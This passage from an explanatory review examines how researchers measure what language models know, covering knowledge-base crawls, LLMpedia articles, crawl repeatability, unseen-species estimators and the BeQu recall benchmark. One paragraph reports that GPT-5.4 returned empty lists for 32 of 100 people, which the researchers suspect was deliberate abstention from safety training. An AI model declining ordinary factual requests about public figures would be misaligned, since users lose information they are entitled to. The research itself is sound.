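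This reduced 2.3 million distinct names to 1.6 million entities, and separated 132,000 entities that share a name with at least one other. In a version that identified entities by name alone, 365 entities were listed as members of the Eurozone. In GPTKB 2.0 there are 30, and the true figure is 21. In samples of 100 checked by hand, 9 percent of the merges between different names were wrong, and 5 percent of entities still had a duplicate.

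The 6.1 million entities in v1.5 therefore probably include many duplicates. Ghosh and colleagues could confirm only about 2 percent, using aliases that GPT-4.1 itself had listed. If v1.5 had as many surplus names as GPTKB 2.0 had before merging, it would contain about 4.2 million distinct entities.

### What GPT-4.1 talked about

In *Mining the Mind*, Ghosh and colleagues analysed the contents of v1.5. People were by far the largest group, followed by films and companies with about 123,000 each, then books and songs. They sorted a random sample of 1,000 entities by field. The humanities made up 60 percent and the arts 23.8 percent, compared with 4 percent for technology, 1.3 percent for engineering and 0.2 percent for science.

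In GPT-4.1's own outline of human knowledge, science and engineering had the same rank as the humanities, and the researchers read the contrast as a split in the model's "worldview". A simpler explanation is that the crawl accepts only named entities. History and the arts are full of named people and works, but much of science concerns things like photosynthesis and friction, which don't qualify. The 0.2 percent is therefore weak evidence of how much science GPT-4.1 knows.

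The skew towards the United States is harder to explain away. Americans are heavily overrepresented among the people, and 32 percent of the 63,000 cities are in the United States, compared with 5 percent in Japan, 3.2 percent in India and 2.7 percent in China. Of the companies, 22 percent are American.

Such counts are easy to misread, as the figures for gender show. GPT-4.1 described 16 percent more entities as female than as male, which Ghosh and colleagues attribute to deliberate efforts to reduce bias. But it gave a gender for only about 22 percent of people. In the first GPTKB, GPT-4o-mini explicitly stated a female gender almost twice as often as a male one, yet 47 percent of first names were male and 37 percent female. It was apparently more likely to mention gender for women, and GPT-4.1 may have been too. GPTKB 2.0 is skewed the other way, with 70,000 men and 34,000 women.

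The same analysis can turn up patterns nobody was looking for. Ghosh and colleagues plotted the dates in v1.5 and found sharp peaks at 1753 and 1758. Most of these dates belong to plants and animals, and Carl Linnaeus published the works that founded modern scientific naming in those years. A test writer would probably not think to ask whether a model had memorised thousands of these dates.

### How accurate the crawls are

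Ghosh and colleagues got their figure of 75 percent accuracy for GPT-4.1 by checking every triple in the seed layer and 100 from each of the other layers. Equal samples make it easy to compare layers, but a plain average would give an early layer with a few dozen subjects as much weight as a later one with millions. The weighting makes little difference here because accuracy hardly changed with distance from the seed. The v1.5 team also checked 1,000 random triples with web searches and found 75.5 percent true and 19.5 percent false. A manual check of another 100 found 75 percent true and 14 percent false.

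Of 50 triples that Ghosh and colleagues could not verify, 32 had the wrong object, usually something related to the right one. For example, GPT-4.1 named William McKinley, the US president who died in 1901, as the current representative of a congressional district in Ohio. Nine had a problem with the subject, such as a British officer who never existed. The other nine had a dubious relation, probably because the software had merged relations wrongly.

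The 75 percent figure covers facts that the model itself selected. Its selection sets the weights w(q) in the formula for M(R), and its accuracy can rise if it produces fewer facts. Before building GPTKB 2.0, Hu and colleagues tried three models on 100 entities. GPT-5.1 produced a median of 47 triples per entity, and 83.5 percent of a sample were true. The much smaller GPT-5-nano produced a median of 8, and 86.5 percent of a sample were true. A ranking by accuracy would put GPT-5-nano first, even though it produced far fewer correct facts.

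Better models account for part of the rise in accuracy from 31 to 92.8 percent across the three crawls. When Hu and colleagues graded three models on crawls of about 20,000 entities each, web searches confirmed 38 percent of triples from GPT-4o-mini, 69 percent from Llama 3.1 70B and 78 percent from GPT-4o.

The grading changed too. For GPTKB 2.0, the judge model saw GPT-5.1's description of the subject along with the triple. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) reports that without the description, the true share fell from 92.8 to 80 percent and the false share rose from 0.5 to 7.7 percent. Some of that drop is expected, since the judge may need the description to tell which Munich a triple is about. But v1.5 had no such descriptions, so 80 percent is probably the fairer figure to compare with its 75.5 percent.

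### An encyclopedia written from memory

People usually read a model's knowledge as paragraphs, so Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had models write encyclopedia articles instead of triples. The model marks links in each article, as Wikipedia's editors do, and software selects which links get their own articles. Starting from Vannevar Bush again, GPT-5-mini wrote about a million articles, and Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 wrote about 120,000 each. Smaller crawls on single topics bring the total to about 1.3 million.

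To check the articles GPT-5-mini wrote, the researchers drew 1,000 at random and found that 567 of their subjects had a Wikipedia page. A small judge model, GPT-4.1-nano, extracted up to ten claims from each of those 567 articles and compared them with the Wikipedia page. On average, 68.4 percent of an article's claims were supported, 1.2 percent were refuted and 30.5 percent were unverifiable. The researchers used separate samples to measure how these percentages changed with distance from the seed.

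| Steps from seed | Articles with a Wikipedia page | Supported | Refuted | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 184 of 200 | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| 3 | 168 of 200 | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| 4 | 134 of 200 | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 5 | 111 of 200 | 69.0% | 1.2% | 29.8% |
| 6 | 102 of 200 | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

The 94 percent figure comes from only ten articles, but support clearly declines from the second step onward. For the 433 subjects without a Wikipedia page, the researchers searched a list of approved sites, such as other encyclopedias, government pages and academic publishers. They found usable evidence on 311 of them. Of the claims about those subjects, 57.6 percent were supported, 0.6 percent were refuted and 41.8 percent were unverifiable.

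Saeed and Razniewski conclude that GPT-5-mini does not make more false claims about obscure subjects than about well-known ones. They think some of its claims about obscure subjects are true but cannot be confirmed because there is too little evidence.

### What silent evidence can hide

That conclusion depends on how often the evidence would have exposed a false claim. The judge could mark a claim as refuted only if the evidence explicitly contradicted it. This rule is sensible because the model would otherwise lose credit for every gap in Wikipedia. But if a model invents a prize for a little-known sculptor, a page saying she never won it is unlikely to exist, so the claim counts as unverifiable.

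Let t be the share of claims that are true, s the share of true claims that the evidence confirms, and r the share of false claims that it contradicts. If the judge makes no mistakes, then

supported = t · s

refuted = (1 − t) · r

The study measured the two left-hand sides, 68.4 and 1.2 percent, but there are three unknowns. Very different values fit equally well:

| True claims confirmed (s) | False claims contradicted (r) | Claims that are true (t) |
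|---|---|---|
| 70% | 52% | 98% |
| 75% | 14% | 91% |
| 80% | 8% | 86% |
| 90% | 5% | 76% |

The researchers' reading corresponds roughly to the first row, where evidence contradicts false claims nearly as often as it confirms true ones. That is plausible for a birth year, since a page that gives the right year contradicts every wrong one. It is much less plausible for a person's pupils, influences or minor awards, which few pages list in full. True claims are also easier to check than false ones, because the model may have learned them from the same page that serves as evidence. The best way to settle this would be to have people research a few hundred of the unverifiable claims in depth.

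The 1.2 percent may not be reliable even as a measure of contradicted claims. When Saeed and Razniewski compared crawl settings, they checked 500 articles from a run of 5,000 with the same settings as the main crawl, and found 89.5 percent of claims supported and 4.5 percent refuted. A run that short stays close to the seed, where only 0.6 to 2 percent of claims were refuted in the main test.

The judge's own errors can also distort the results. A human annotator reviewed 33 of its verdicts of each kind and agreed with 29 of the 33 "supported" ones. If even one in 33 "supported" claims were actually refuted, the refuted share would rise by about 2 percentage points, because supported claims are much more common than refuted ones. The review's reported figures also seem inconsistent, since the annotator agreed with 81.8 percent of the "refuted" verdicts, or 27 of 33, but found only 24 refuted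 claims in the whole sample.

*LLMpedia* also points out that GPT-5-mini's MMLU score is more than 21 points higher than the 68.4 percent, and concludes that benchmarks overstate how reliable models are in long answers. But the two figures measure different things, because every MMLU question has an answer in a key, while unverifiable claims count as failures in the 68.4 percent figure. Leaving those claims out gives a precision of 97.1 percent, which is higher than the MMLU score. The result also depends on the choice of subjects. In a separate test on 1,000 of Wikipedia's most-edited subjects, 86 percent of GPT-5-mini's claims were supported.

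The paper's two conclusions are also hard to reconcile. If most of the unverifiable claims are true, GPT-5-mini is much more reliable than the 68.4 percent figure implies, and the gap with MMLU largely disappears. If many are false, the low share of refuted claims understates the model's errors.

### Crawling the same model twice

A single crawl of a large model is expensive, so Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, tested repeatability with small crawls. They restricted each crawl to one topic: ancient Babylon, the television series *The Big Bang Theory*, or the DAX 40, an index of German companies. With GPT-4.1-mini, ten crawls of each topic produced similar totals. The Babylon crawls, for example, found about 1,670 entities on average, with a standard deviation of about 200.

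The contents varied much more than the totals. The researchers measured exact overlap as the number of entities two crawls share divided by the number that appear in either. They also counted close matches, which allow for different wording such as "Marduk Temple" and "Temple of Marduk". For Babylon, the averages over pairs of crawls were:

| What changed between crawls | Exact overlap | Close matches |
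|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33% | 58% |
| Seed | 33% | 58% |
| Randomness setting | 32% | 57% |
| Model (only those that finished) | 27% | 50% |
| Language, after translation into English | 6% | 28% |

An exact overlap of 33 percent means that two crawls of equal size share about half of their entities. Whether the seed was King Hammurabi or a minor goddess made no noticeable difference, which supports Hu and colleagues' view that starting from Vannevar Bush was harmless. Language made a large difference, although some of the drop comes from machine translation errors.

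Repeated crawls differ because one missing link can remove everything the crawl would have reached through it. Yahweh appeared in one Babylon crawl but not in another, where the entity that would have led to him was missing. Obscure entities were the least stable. Exact overlap was 51 percent for the quarter of entities with the most information on Wikidata, but 22 percent for those not on Wikidata at all. The Celestial Bull had seven triples in two of the ten crawls and none in the other eight.

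Giordano and Razniewski suggest repeating a crawl and keeping only what appears several times, for example in at least three of ten crawls. This makes the results more stable, but it will tend to remove obscure entities, the ones a crawl is best placed to discover.

These results help in judging how much the three models in *LLMpedia* differ. Only 7.3 percent of the subjects that any of the models wrote about appeared in all three models' first 120,000 articles, and Saeed and Razniewski attribute this to genuine differences in knowledge. The overlap looks larger as a share of each model's own list, of which the 20,417 common subjects make up about 17 percent.

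Even three crawls of the same model would not overlap completely. In the Babylon experiment, sets of three identical runs shared between 564 and 689 entities, or 34 to 41 percent of an average run. The two experiments differ in scope, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that differences between models explain only part of the low overlap.

The cutoff explains some of the rest. When DeepSeek-V3 and Llama stopped at about 120,000 articles, their crawls had accepted about 396,000 and 498,000 subjects, most of which had no article yet. A subject missing from one model's articles may have been further back in its queue. To find out whether one model knows things that another doesn't, testers could ask each model about the subjects that only the other wrote about.

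### Whether a crawl ever ends

All 30 English topic crawls with GPT-4.1-mini ended by themselves, usually within three hours. The crawls took about 20 layers for Babylon, 11 for *The Big Bang Theory* and eight for the DAX 40. Two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.3 70B, also finished their Babylon crawls.

Crawls in Italian, German and French were still running when the researchers stopped them after 96 hours. The Italian crawl had 11,759 entities by then, while the Turkish one had finished with 412. Many of the extra entities were slight variations on existing names, such as "government of Elam" followed by "government of Elam during the Babylonian period". Llama 4 Scout produced 440,000 entities on Babylon without finishing, including invented Wikidata identification numbers. Another model, Teuken, kept adding the syllable "mu" to the end of a name, and each longer version counted as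 a new entity.

A simple calculation shows why some crawls stop and others run away. Suppose each entity leads on average to k entities that have not come up before. If k stays below 1, the expected number of entities that descend from one starting point, including itself, is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

This is 2 for k = 0.5, 10 for k = 0.9 and 100 for k = 0.99. If k stays above 1, the crawl can grow without limit. For real things k must eventually fall, because there were only so many Babylonian kings, for example, but a model can keep inventing names indefinitely. GPT-4o-mini produced fictional characters called "Agent 71" and "Agent 72", and a model that will describe Agent 72 may well go on to mention Agent 73. The instruction to return an empty list for unknown subjects is meant to stop such chains, but it works only if the model recognises that it doesn't know the subject.

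Nobody has yet finished a crawl of general knowledge. Giordano and Razniewski acknowledge that a single topic on which the model tends to invent things could keep a crawl going indefinitely. Their topics finished within about 20 layers, so they propose that a crawl stopped at layer n has probably completed every topic it reached by layer n − 20. This rule would help justify stopping a very deep crawl, but GPTKB and v1.5 stopped at layer 10, so it gives no reason to assume that they completed any topic as broad as ancient Babylon. They may have finished some narrow ones. LLMpedia's largest crawl went only six steps from the seed and never followed the links from 84 percent of its subjects.

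### New biases in place of old ones

Crawls can reach subjects that fixed question sets miss because existing databases omit them. In a random sample from GPTKB 2.0, 36.8 percent of entities were not in Wikidata, and checks confirmed that 90.5 percent of those exist. If the sample is representative, the crawl found about 530,000 real entities that a test drawn from Wikidata could not cover.

But a crawl can find only the entities that appear in the model's answers about other things. Suppose an obscure painter studied under a famous one. An answer about the pupil may well name the teacher, but an answer about the teacher will probably list fifty better-known facts before it names the pupil. A crawl that starts among famous people has to reach the pupil through the teacher, and may never do so.

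Marriages show how one-sided links can be. The first GPTKB has 318,000 triples that name someone's spouse, but only 8,000 have a counterpart in the other direction. Ghosh and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for 100 such missing counterparts. It gave the right name 9 percent of the time, gave no answer 13 percent of the time, and otherwise named the wrong person. This is the reversal curse again, and here it limits which people a crawl can find. Changing the seed doesn't help if every route to an obscure person has the same weakness.

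The English prompts are another limit. In a count by region, GPTKB 2.0 has 86,000 results for the United States and 1,000 for China. Nobody has run a crawl of the same size in Chinese to see how far these counts would change, but they could change a great deal, since the Babylon crawls in different languages had so little in common.

Triples also restrict what a crawl can record. They suit facts such as birthplaces and employers, but cannot easily express a fact that relates three things, a condition or an explanation. GPT-5.1 sometimes got around this by inventing a single-use relation, such as "distanceToDresden" to record that Chemnitz is 75 kilometres away. Articles avoid this restriction, but LLMpedia's software still follows links only to things it classifies as worth an encyclopedia entry. Neither kind of crawl would prompt the model to explain how to repair a bicycle or what to do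 about a late rent payment.

Most of the evidence on large crawls comes from one circle of researchers. Simon Razniewski co-wrote the papers on all three versions of GPTKB, on LLMpedia and on repeatability. The large crawls also all start from Vannevar Bush. A crawl by another team with different prompts would show how much the findings depend on these researchers' choices.

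## Estimating what the model has not said

Two crawls of the same model on the same topic can each contain hundreds of things that the other lacks, so neither fully lists what the model could say. Researchers have tried to estimate what is missing by measuring how often a model repeats itself and by comparing its answers with facts collected from other sources.

### Corbet's butterflies

In the early 1940s a naturalist named Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya. He caught 118 species only once, 74 twice, 44 three times, 24 four times and so on. He then asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2016), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, describe a formula from 1956, by Good and Toulmin, that answers this by adding and subtracting the counts in turn:

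118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … − 12 + 6 = 75

The formula looks odd, but the reason it works is short. Suppose Corbet catches a certain species λ times on average in two years, and that each catch is independent of the others. The chance of catching it exactly i times is then e^(−λ) · λ^i / i!. The chance that he misses it in the first two years and catches it in the next two is

e^(−λ) · (1 − e^(−λ)) = e^(−λ) · (λ − λ²/2! + λ³/3! − …)

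The terms on the right are the chances of catching it once, twice, three times and so on, with alternating signs. Adding them over all species gives the number of species he should expect to catch once, minus the number he should expect to catch twice, and so on. Corbet's table gives an estimate of each number, so nobody needs to know λ for any species.

For a second period t times as long as the first, the formula multiplies the number of species caught i times by t^i. This works well up to t = 1 but becomes unreliable beyond that. For four more years (t = 2), Corbet's 15 counts would predict 8,388 new species, and the 6 species caught 15 times would alone contribute 6 × 2^15, or 196,608. In the 1970s Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted made the formula more stable by shrinking the weights on the species caught most often. They wanted to know how many words Shakespeare knew but never used.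 *The Statistical Compass* (2026) explains that they treated his known writings as the sample and his words as the species.

### Counting theorems

The same method can be applied to a language model if each fact it states counts as a species. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, did this with a procedure called KnowSum. To estimate how many mathematical theorems a model can name, they asked it 30,000 times for 20 theorem names, and told it to aim for variety and include rare ones. They looked up each name in Wikipedia, ProofWiki and MathSciNet, a database of mathematical publications, and discarded names with no match. They merged names that led to the same page, so "Theorem of Pythagoras" and "Pythagorean theorem" counted as one. Then they counted how many theorems had come up once, twice and so on, and used Efron and Thisted's formula to extrapolate:

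new items = Σ h_s · n_s, where h_s = −(−t)^s · P(Bin(k, 1/(t+1)) ≥ s)

Here n_s is the number of items that came up exactly s times, and t is the number of further queries divided by the number already made. The sum runs from s = 1 to a cutoff k that the tester chooses. P is the chance of at least s heads in k tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 1/(t+1). P falls as s rises, which limits the weight of the higher counts.

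Suppose a model names 40 items once and 12 items twice, and a tester wants to predict how many new items the same number of further queries would produce, with k = 2. Since t = 1, the coin is fair. The chance of at least one head in two tosses is 0.75 and of two heads 0.25, so h₁ = 0.75 and h₂ = −0.25. The tester should expect 0.75 × 40 − 0.25 × 12 = 27 new items.

The prediction depends heavily on how well the tester merges duplicates. If 20 of the 40 items seen once were ten items under two names each, correct merging would leave 20 items seen once and 22 seen twice, and the prediction would fall from 27 to 9.5. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies similar statistics to items such as the criteria in a grading rubric. When its software merged two items only if they shared at least half of their combined words, nearly every item counted as new and the supply of items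 looked unlimited. According to the paper, merging this way leaves paraphrases separate and so exaggerates how much is new.

Li and colleagues tested nine models. The table gives each model's theorem count and the number of valid names in all its replies. The second number follows from the frequencies the paper reports and also includes laws, lemmas and similar items.

| Model | Valid names | Different theorems seen | Estimated total |
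|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 488,000 | 1,432 | 1,706 |
| Llama 3 3B | 429,000 | 1,035 | 1,331 |
| Mistral 7B | 17,000 | 753 | 1,194 |
| GPT-4o | 536,000 | 702 | 1,189 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95,000 | 444 | 1,162 |
| GPT-3.5 | 545,000 | 868 | 1,064 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 461,000 | 100 | 515 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 570,000 | 148 | 241 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92,000 | 120 | 201 |

GPT-3.5 named more theorems than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o has the higher estimated total. Li and colleagues consider this reversal notable and say it fits expectations, because GPT-4o had more training data.

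### How far the extrapolation can go

To check the method, the researchers hid part of each model's replies and predicted how many new theorems the hidden part would contain. The predictions closely matched the actual counts when the hidden part was up to three times as large as the visible part. This is good evidence that the method works at t = 3, but the totals in the table use t = 100, which means predicting the results of 3 million further queries.

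Orlitsky and colleagues proved that no method is reliable for every distribution once t grows faster than the logarithm of the sample size. Each model was asked for 600,000 names, and the natural logarithm of 600,000 is about 13. They also proved that the formula KnowSum uses, with a suitable k, has a squared error of at most roughly n^(−log₂(1+1/t)), on a scale where the largest possible number of new items is 1. With n = 600,000, this bound is about 0.004 at t = 3 and 0.83 at t = 100. Always guessing half the largest possible number would guarantee a squared error of at most 0.25. These bounds cover the worst case, and real theorem counts may be easier to extrapolate, but a validation that stops at t = 3 can't show that they are.

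The weights at t = 100 show the problem more directly. For GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 the researchers used k = 8, which gives these values:

| Times seen | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 7.7 | −26.4 | 52.4 | −65.2 | 52.0 | −25.9 | 7.4 | −0.9 |

If one theorem that GPT-4o named three times had come up a fourth time, GPT-4o's estimated total would have fallen by about 118, almost all of its lead of 125 over GPT-3.5. The reversal could therefore easily be due to chance, and the paper's table of totals has no margins of error.

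Li and colleagues chose t = 100 partly because their estimates stopped growing at around t = 80. But with k fixed, the estimate levels off for any model, even one that could keep producing new theorems forever, because the eight weights approach 8, −28, 56, −70, 56, −28, 8 and −1 as t increases.

Some of the estimated totals are also impossible, because a category comes out smaller than one of its own subcategories. The estimate for DeepSeek-V3 is 241 theorems, but only 203 items when the count also includes lemmas, laws and nine other kinds of mathematical item. Gemini's total falls from 515 to 478 in the same way. In a parallel test on diseases, the estimate for Mistral is 1,723 diseases of specific parts of the body, but only 1,276 diseases of all kinds.

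It is much easier to estimate how likely the next name is to be new. One estimate is the share of all draws whose name came up exactly once. Kalai and colleagues, who apply this statistic to training data, cite a guarantee for independent draws. With 600,000 such draws, the estimate would be within 0.7 percentage points of the true probability 95 percent of the time. But we can't tell from this probability how many items are missing, because a 0.1 percent chance of something new could come from ten unseen theorems or from ten thousand.

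### Variety and knowledge

KnowSum probably measures how varied a model's replies to one prompt are. Its estimates imply that Llama 3 3B, a small model, knows more than six times as many theorems as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and that Mistral 7B knows slightly more than GPT-4o, which is hard to believe. In 30,000 replies, Gemini named the Pythagorean theorem 30,000 times and its next most common valid theorem 29,989 times. A model that gives nearly the same list every time will have a low total however much mathematics it knows.

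The rest of the paper supports this explanation. Li and colleagues use the same formula to measure the diversity of replies when they ask models to imagine a dream job for a language model, a question with no wrong answers. DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini, which named few theorems, gave only 7 and 3 different jobs respectively in 1,000 replies each, and the researchers think these models generate text more deterministically. Estimated totals also rose when the researchers increased the randomness of the replies, gave clearer instructions or asked for more names at a time, although none of these changes adds to what a model has stored.

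The formula assumes independent draws, but twenty names in one reply are not independent. A model that has just listed Fermat's Last Theorem will probably not repeat it and may go on to other famous results. Treating each whole reply as one draw would help, but the names within it would still depend on one another.

It also assumes that every later query uses the same prompt and settings and an unchanged model, so the estimate covers only what that prompt would eventually produce. Asking for theorems in topology might produce hundreds that a general request for theorems never would, and the counts from the general request would give no sign of them.

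Verification has to be reliable too, because mistakes among rarely seen items carry large weights. Mistral's eight most frequent "theorems" include "List of Theorems", with 574 appearances, and "Theorem", with 279. Both match a page in one of the databases, but neither is a theorem. A real theorem with no page would not count. Li and colleagues acknowledge that even naming a theorem correctly shows little understanding of it.

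The estimate of 201 would be easy to test directly. The databases contain 2,558 entries with "theorem" in their names, so a tester could draw 200 at random and ask Claude to state each one. If Claude got 100 right, it would know roughly 1,300 of the 2,558, and 201 would be far too low as a measure of its knowledge.

The nine models are old now, and later researchers have mostly used this kind of statistic for other purposes. *UCS* (2026) uses it to help select worked examples for prompts. It limits the influence of high counts and sets negative estimates to zero, which are sensible precautions because the weights are large. Better formulas may also help. *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms* (2025) revisited Shakespeare's vocabulary and found that a newer estimator came closest to the true values, particularly for t of 1 or more.

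*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates a model's total capacity for facts without asking it for lists. It uses questions about obscure researchers, the founding years of institutions and other facts that a model can't work out from general principles. Among models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the total number of parameters explained 67 percent of the variation in this capacity, compared with 41 percent for the number used per token. This allows rough comparisons between closed models, although differences in training also affect the scores. The estimate doesn't show which facts a model is missing.

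### Comparing answers with a reference corpus

Someone who has an independent list of facts about a subject can check how many of them the model mentions. Giordano and Razniewski (2026) built the BeQu benchmark on this idea in *Beyond Questions*. They give a model the name of a subject and ask it to list, as triples, all the facts it knows about it. They use the prompt from the GPTKB crawls but don't follow the links.

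BeQu covers 10,000 subjects drawn at random from Wikipedia. Each has an article of at least 2,000 characters and at least ten statements in Wikidata, and a language model removed names it classified as ambiguous or uninformative. The reference corpus for each subject consists of its Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents. A language model extracted triples from the article and from short excerpts of the web documents.

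The benchmark then compares the model's triples with the corpus in both directions. Precision is the share of the model's triples that the corpus supports. For each triple, software finds the ten most relevant passages, and an LLM judge decides whether they support it, contradict it or leave it open. Recall is the share of corpus triples that, according to the judge, are implied by the model's triples about the same subject. F1 combines the two and stays close to the lower figure, so a model can't score high through precision alone.

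In the October 2026 revision, Giordano and Razniewski tested 20 models on 500 of the subjects. They averaged the results over five runs, with about 1,000 triples judged in each direction per run. The whole study cost about $705, a small fraction of the cost of crawling GPT-4.1. These are seven of the models:

| Model | Triples per subject | Precision | Contradicted | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
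| GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 67.1% | 4.7% | 26.4% | 0.378 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.9 | 70.9% | 2.8% | 25.0% | 0.370 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44.8 | 39.3% | 4.1% | 34.9% | 0.370 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.7 | 58.2% | 5.8% | 24.5% | 0.345 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 41.5 | 21.7% | 8.0% | 22.8% | 0.222 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 4.2 | 82.7% | 2.5% | 8.9% | 0.160 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6.4 | 44.5% | 18.2% | 6.7% | 0.117 |

GPT-5.4 has the highest F1 of all 20 models, but its lead over the two Gemini models is small compared with the variation between runs. Gemini 3 Flash has the highest recall and GPT-5 Nano the highest precision. Among the ten models with published sizes, larger ones generally have a higher F1 (a correlation of 0.85 with the logarithm of size), which fits the findings of *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*.

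BeQu counts triples that the passages neither confirm nor contradict as failures, so its precision is the share of all triples judged true, which probably understates the models' accuracy. Leaving out the undecided triples would raise GPT-5.4's precision from 67 to 93 percent and Gemini 3 Flash's from 39 to 91 percent. Some of these triples are certainly true. For example, the judge could not decide whether Derozio Memorial College is in Rajarhat, a locality in Kolkata, because the passages mentioned only Kolkata.

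### How the request changes recall

The wording of the prompt can double a model's recall. Llama 4 Scout's recall of the reference facts rose from 6.4 percent with the GPTKB prompt to 12.8 percent with the prompt from an earlier crawl by other researchers, and its F1 rose from 0.112 to 0.191. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 did worse with the older prompt, so neither prompt was best for all three models.

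Giordano and Razniewski also gave the models a fixed list of permitted relations from Schema.org, a standard vocabulary for describing things on web pages. For GPT-5.4, this raised precision from 55 to 77 percent but cut recall from 25 to 12 percent. Most of the lost recall was due to the fixed list, since recall was 22 percent when the model could follow the vocabulary without keeping to a list.

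Asking for more facts had a limited effect. The smallest request suggested 5 to 10 facts for popular subjects and one for obscure subjects. The largest suggested 20 times as many for popular subjects and 10 times as many for obscure ones. Between the smallest and largest requests, GPT-5.4's output rose from 11 to 26 triples per subject, but its recall rose only from 21 to 27 percent.

More reasoning made little difference to GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it raised Claude Opus 4.6's recall from 17 percent at low effort to 31 percent at high effort and lowered its precision from 71 to 54 percent. At low effort, Opus returned an empty list for 90 of the 500 subjects, compared with 15 at high effort, and gave about half as many triples as it did at high effort. If recall was typical on the 75 additional subjects it answered at high effort, they would explain only about 3 points of the gain,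 so most of it must come from longer lists.

The first version of the study had nearly the opposite result for Opus. That version used 200 subjects and a different judge model. Opus ranked first with an F1 of 0.473 and did best at low effort, scoring 0.484. In the revision, Opus ranked fifth and scored 0.277 at low effort. The cause of the difference is unclear because the subjects, the judge and the date of testing all changed. Small gaps in either ranking may not be meaningful.

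### What low recall means

A model that leaves out three quarters of the reference facts may still know most of them. The GPTKB prompt encourages short answers about less popular subjects. If the corpus has 60 facts about a minor railway line and the model lists ten of them correctly, its recall is about 17 percent, even if it could have answered questions about all 60.

Results for successive GPT models also suggest that recall depends on willingness to answer. In a test with the earlier judge, F1 was 0.232 for GPT-5, 0.453 for GPT-5.1, 0.284 for GPT-5.2 and 0.507 for GPT-5.5, and most of the variation came from recall. OpenAI's models are unlikely to have gained a large body of facts, lost it in the next version and then gained it again. In Calderon and colleagues' test of encoding, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 differed by only about 3 points, far too little to explain such large changes, though the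 two studies used different facts.

GPT-5.4's empty answers about people are another example. The revision tests 100 subjects in each of ten fields, and all three models did worst on people. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of the 100 people, and for no more than 16 subjects in any other field. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that it deliberately abstained, possibly because of safety training. Its recall across all 100 people was 13.5 percent. If the 32 were otherwise typical, its recall on the other 68 was about 20 percent, roughly the same as its overall recall on places and artifacts.

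Reticence may not be the whole explanation. The prompt told models to return an empty list if they didn't know the subject, so GPT-5.4 could have been following that instruction for people it didn't know. DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Scout also had their lowest F1 on people, which suggests that random people from Wikipedia are harder than the other subjects. Asking GPT-5.4 when each of the 32 people was born and what they did for a living would help distinguish these explanations.

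### Invented subjects

A model should write nothing about a subject that doesn't exist, so BeQu also includes 100 invented subjects. An earlier list of ten had some plausible names, such as the Valdora Strait, and some absurd ones, such as the National Archive of Future Events. The table compares how often three models wrote something about real subjects in the main test and about the invented ones. The figures for real subjects are upper limits, because the published counts may include subjects that a model added.

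| Model | Real subjects | Invented subjects | Triples about invented subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | at most 90% | 22% | 213 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | at most 98% | 43% | 1,944 |
| Llama 4 Scout | at most 68% | 91% | 617 |

GPT-5.4 left most invented subjects blank and wrote about most real ones, so an empty list from it is some evidence that it doesn't know the subject. Llama 4 Scout was more likely to write about invented subjects than real ones, so an empty list from it is no such evidence. The invented names may be easier to write about because they can describe the subject. A model can infer from "International Airport of Andorra", another name from the earlier list, that the subject is an airport in Andorra, but a real person's name gives no such help.

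Testers need to check invented subjects before each use. The earlier list included "iPhone 19 Pro", a name Apple might one day give to a phone. Testers also have to make sure that an invented person doesn't share a name with a real one, or they could mark a correct answer as wrong.

### The limits of the corpus

Recall also depends on what the corpus contains. For 100 subjects, Giordano and Razniewski collected up to 200 web documents instead of 20. On average, the first 20 contained 55 percent of the information in the first 50 and 41 percent of that in all 200. If those subjects are typical, GPT-5.4's recall of 26 percent would fall to about 11 percent against the larger corpus if its lists included none of the additional facts, and would stay at 26 percent if they included those facts at the same rate as the others. The researchers say that absolute recall should be read with this in mind,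 but that comparisons between models hold because all of them are measured against the same corpus.

Recall can fall further if the judge counts a fact only when it is stated explicitly. One model described the Ramal de Braga as a railway line and gave its connections, operator and length, but the judge did not count this as covering the reference fact that it is a branch line. In about 7 percent of the cases where the judge found a reference fact neither stated nor contradicted, its explanation described the fact as "not explicitly" stated.

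BeQu gives every reference fact the same weight, so omitting a scientist's Nobel Prize lowers recall only as much as omitting the street where she lived. *Beyond Precision* (2026) proposes a recall measure that weights facts by importance. Suppose a corpus has one fact with a weight of 10 and nine with a weight of 1. An answer that states only the important fact has a plain recall of 10 percent and a weighted recall of 10/19, or 53 percent. The weighted figure better reflects what a reader would want from a short answer, but it depends on weights that someone has to choose.

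Other researchers have tried to find omissions in ordinary prose. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) criticises methods that only compare the number of supported facts with a preset target. In one of its alternatives, a language model compares an answer with source documents and identifies what is missing. Such methods still need suitable sources, and *LongRecall* (2025) describes judging completeness in fully open-ended settings as an unsolved challenge.

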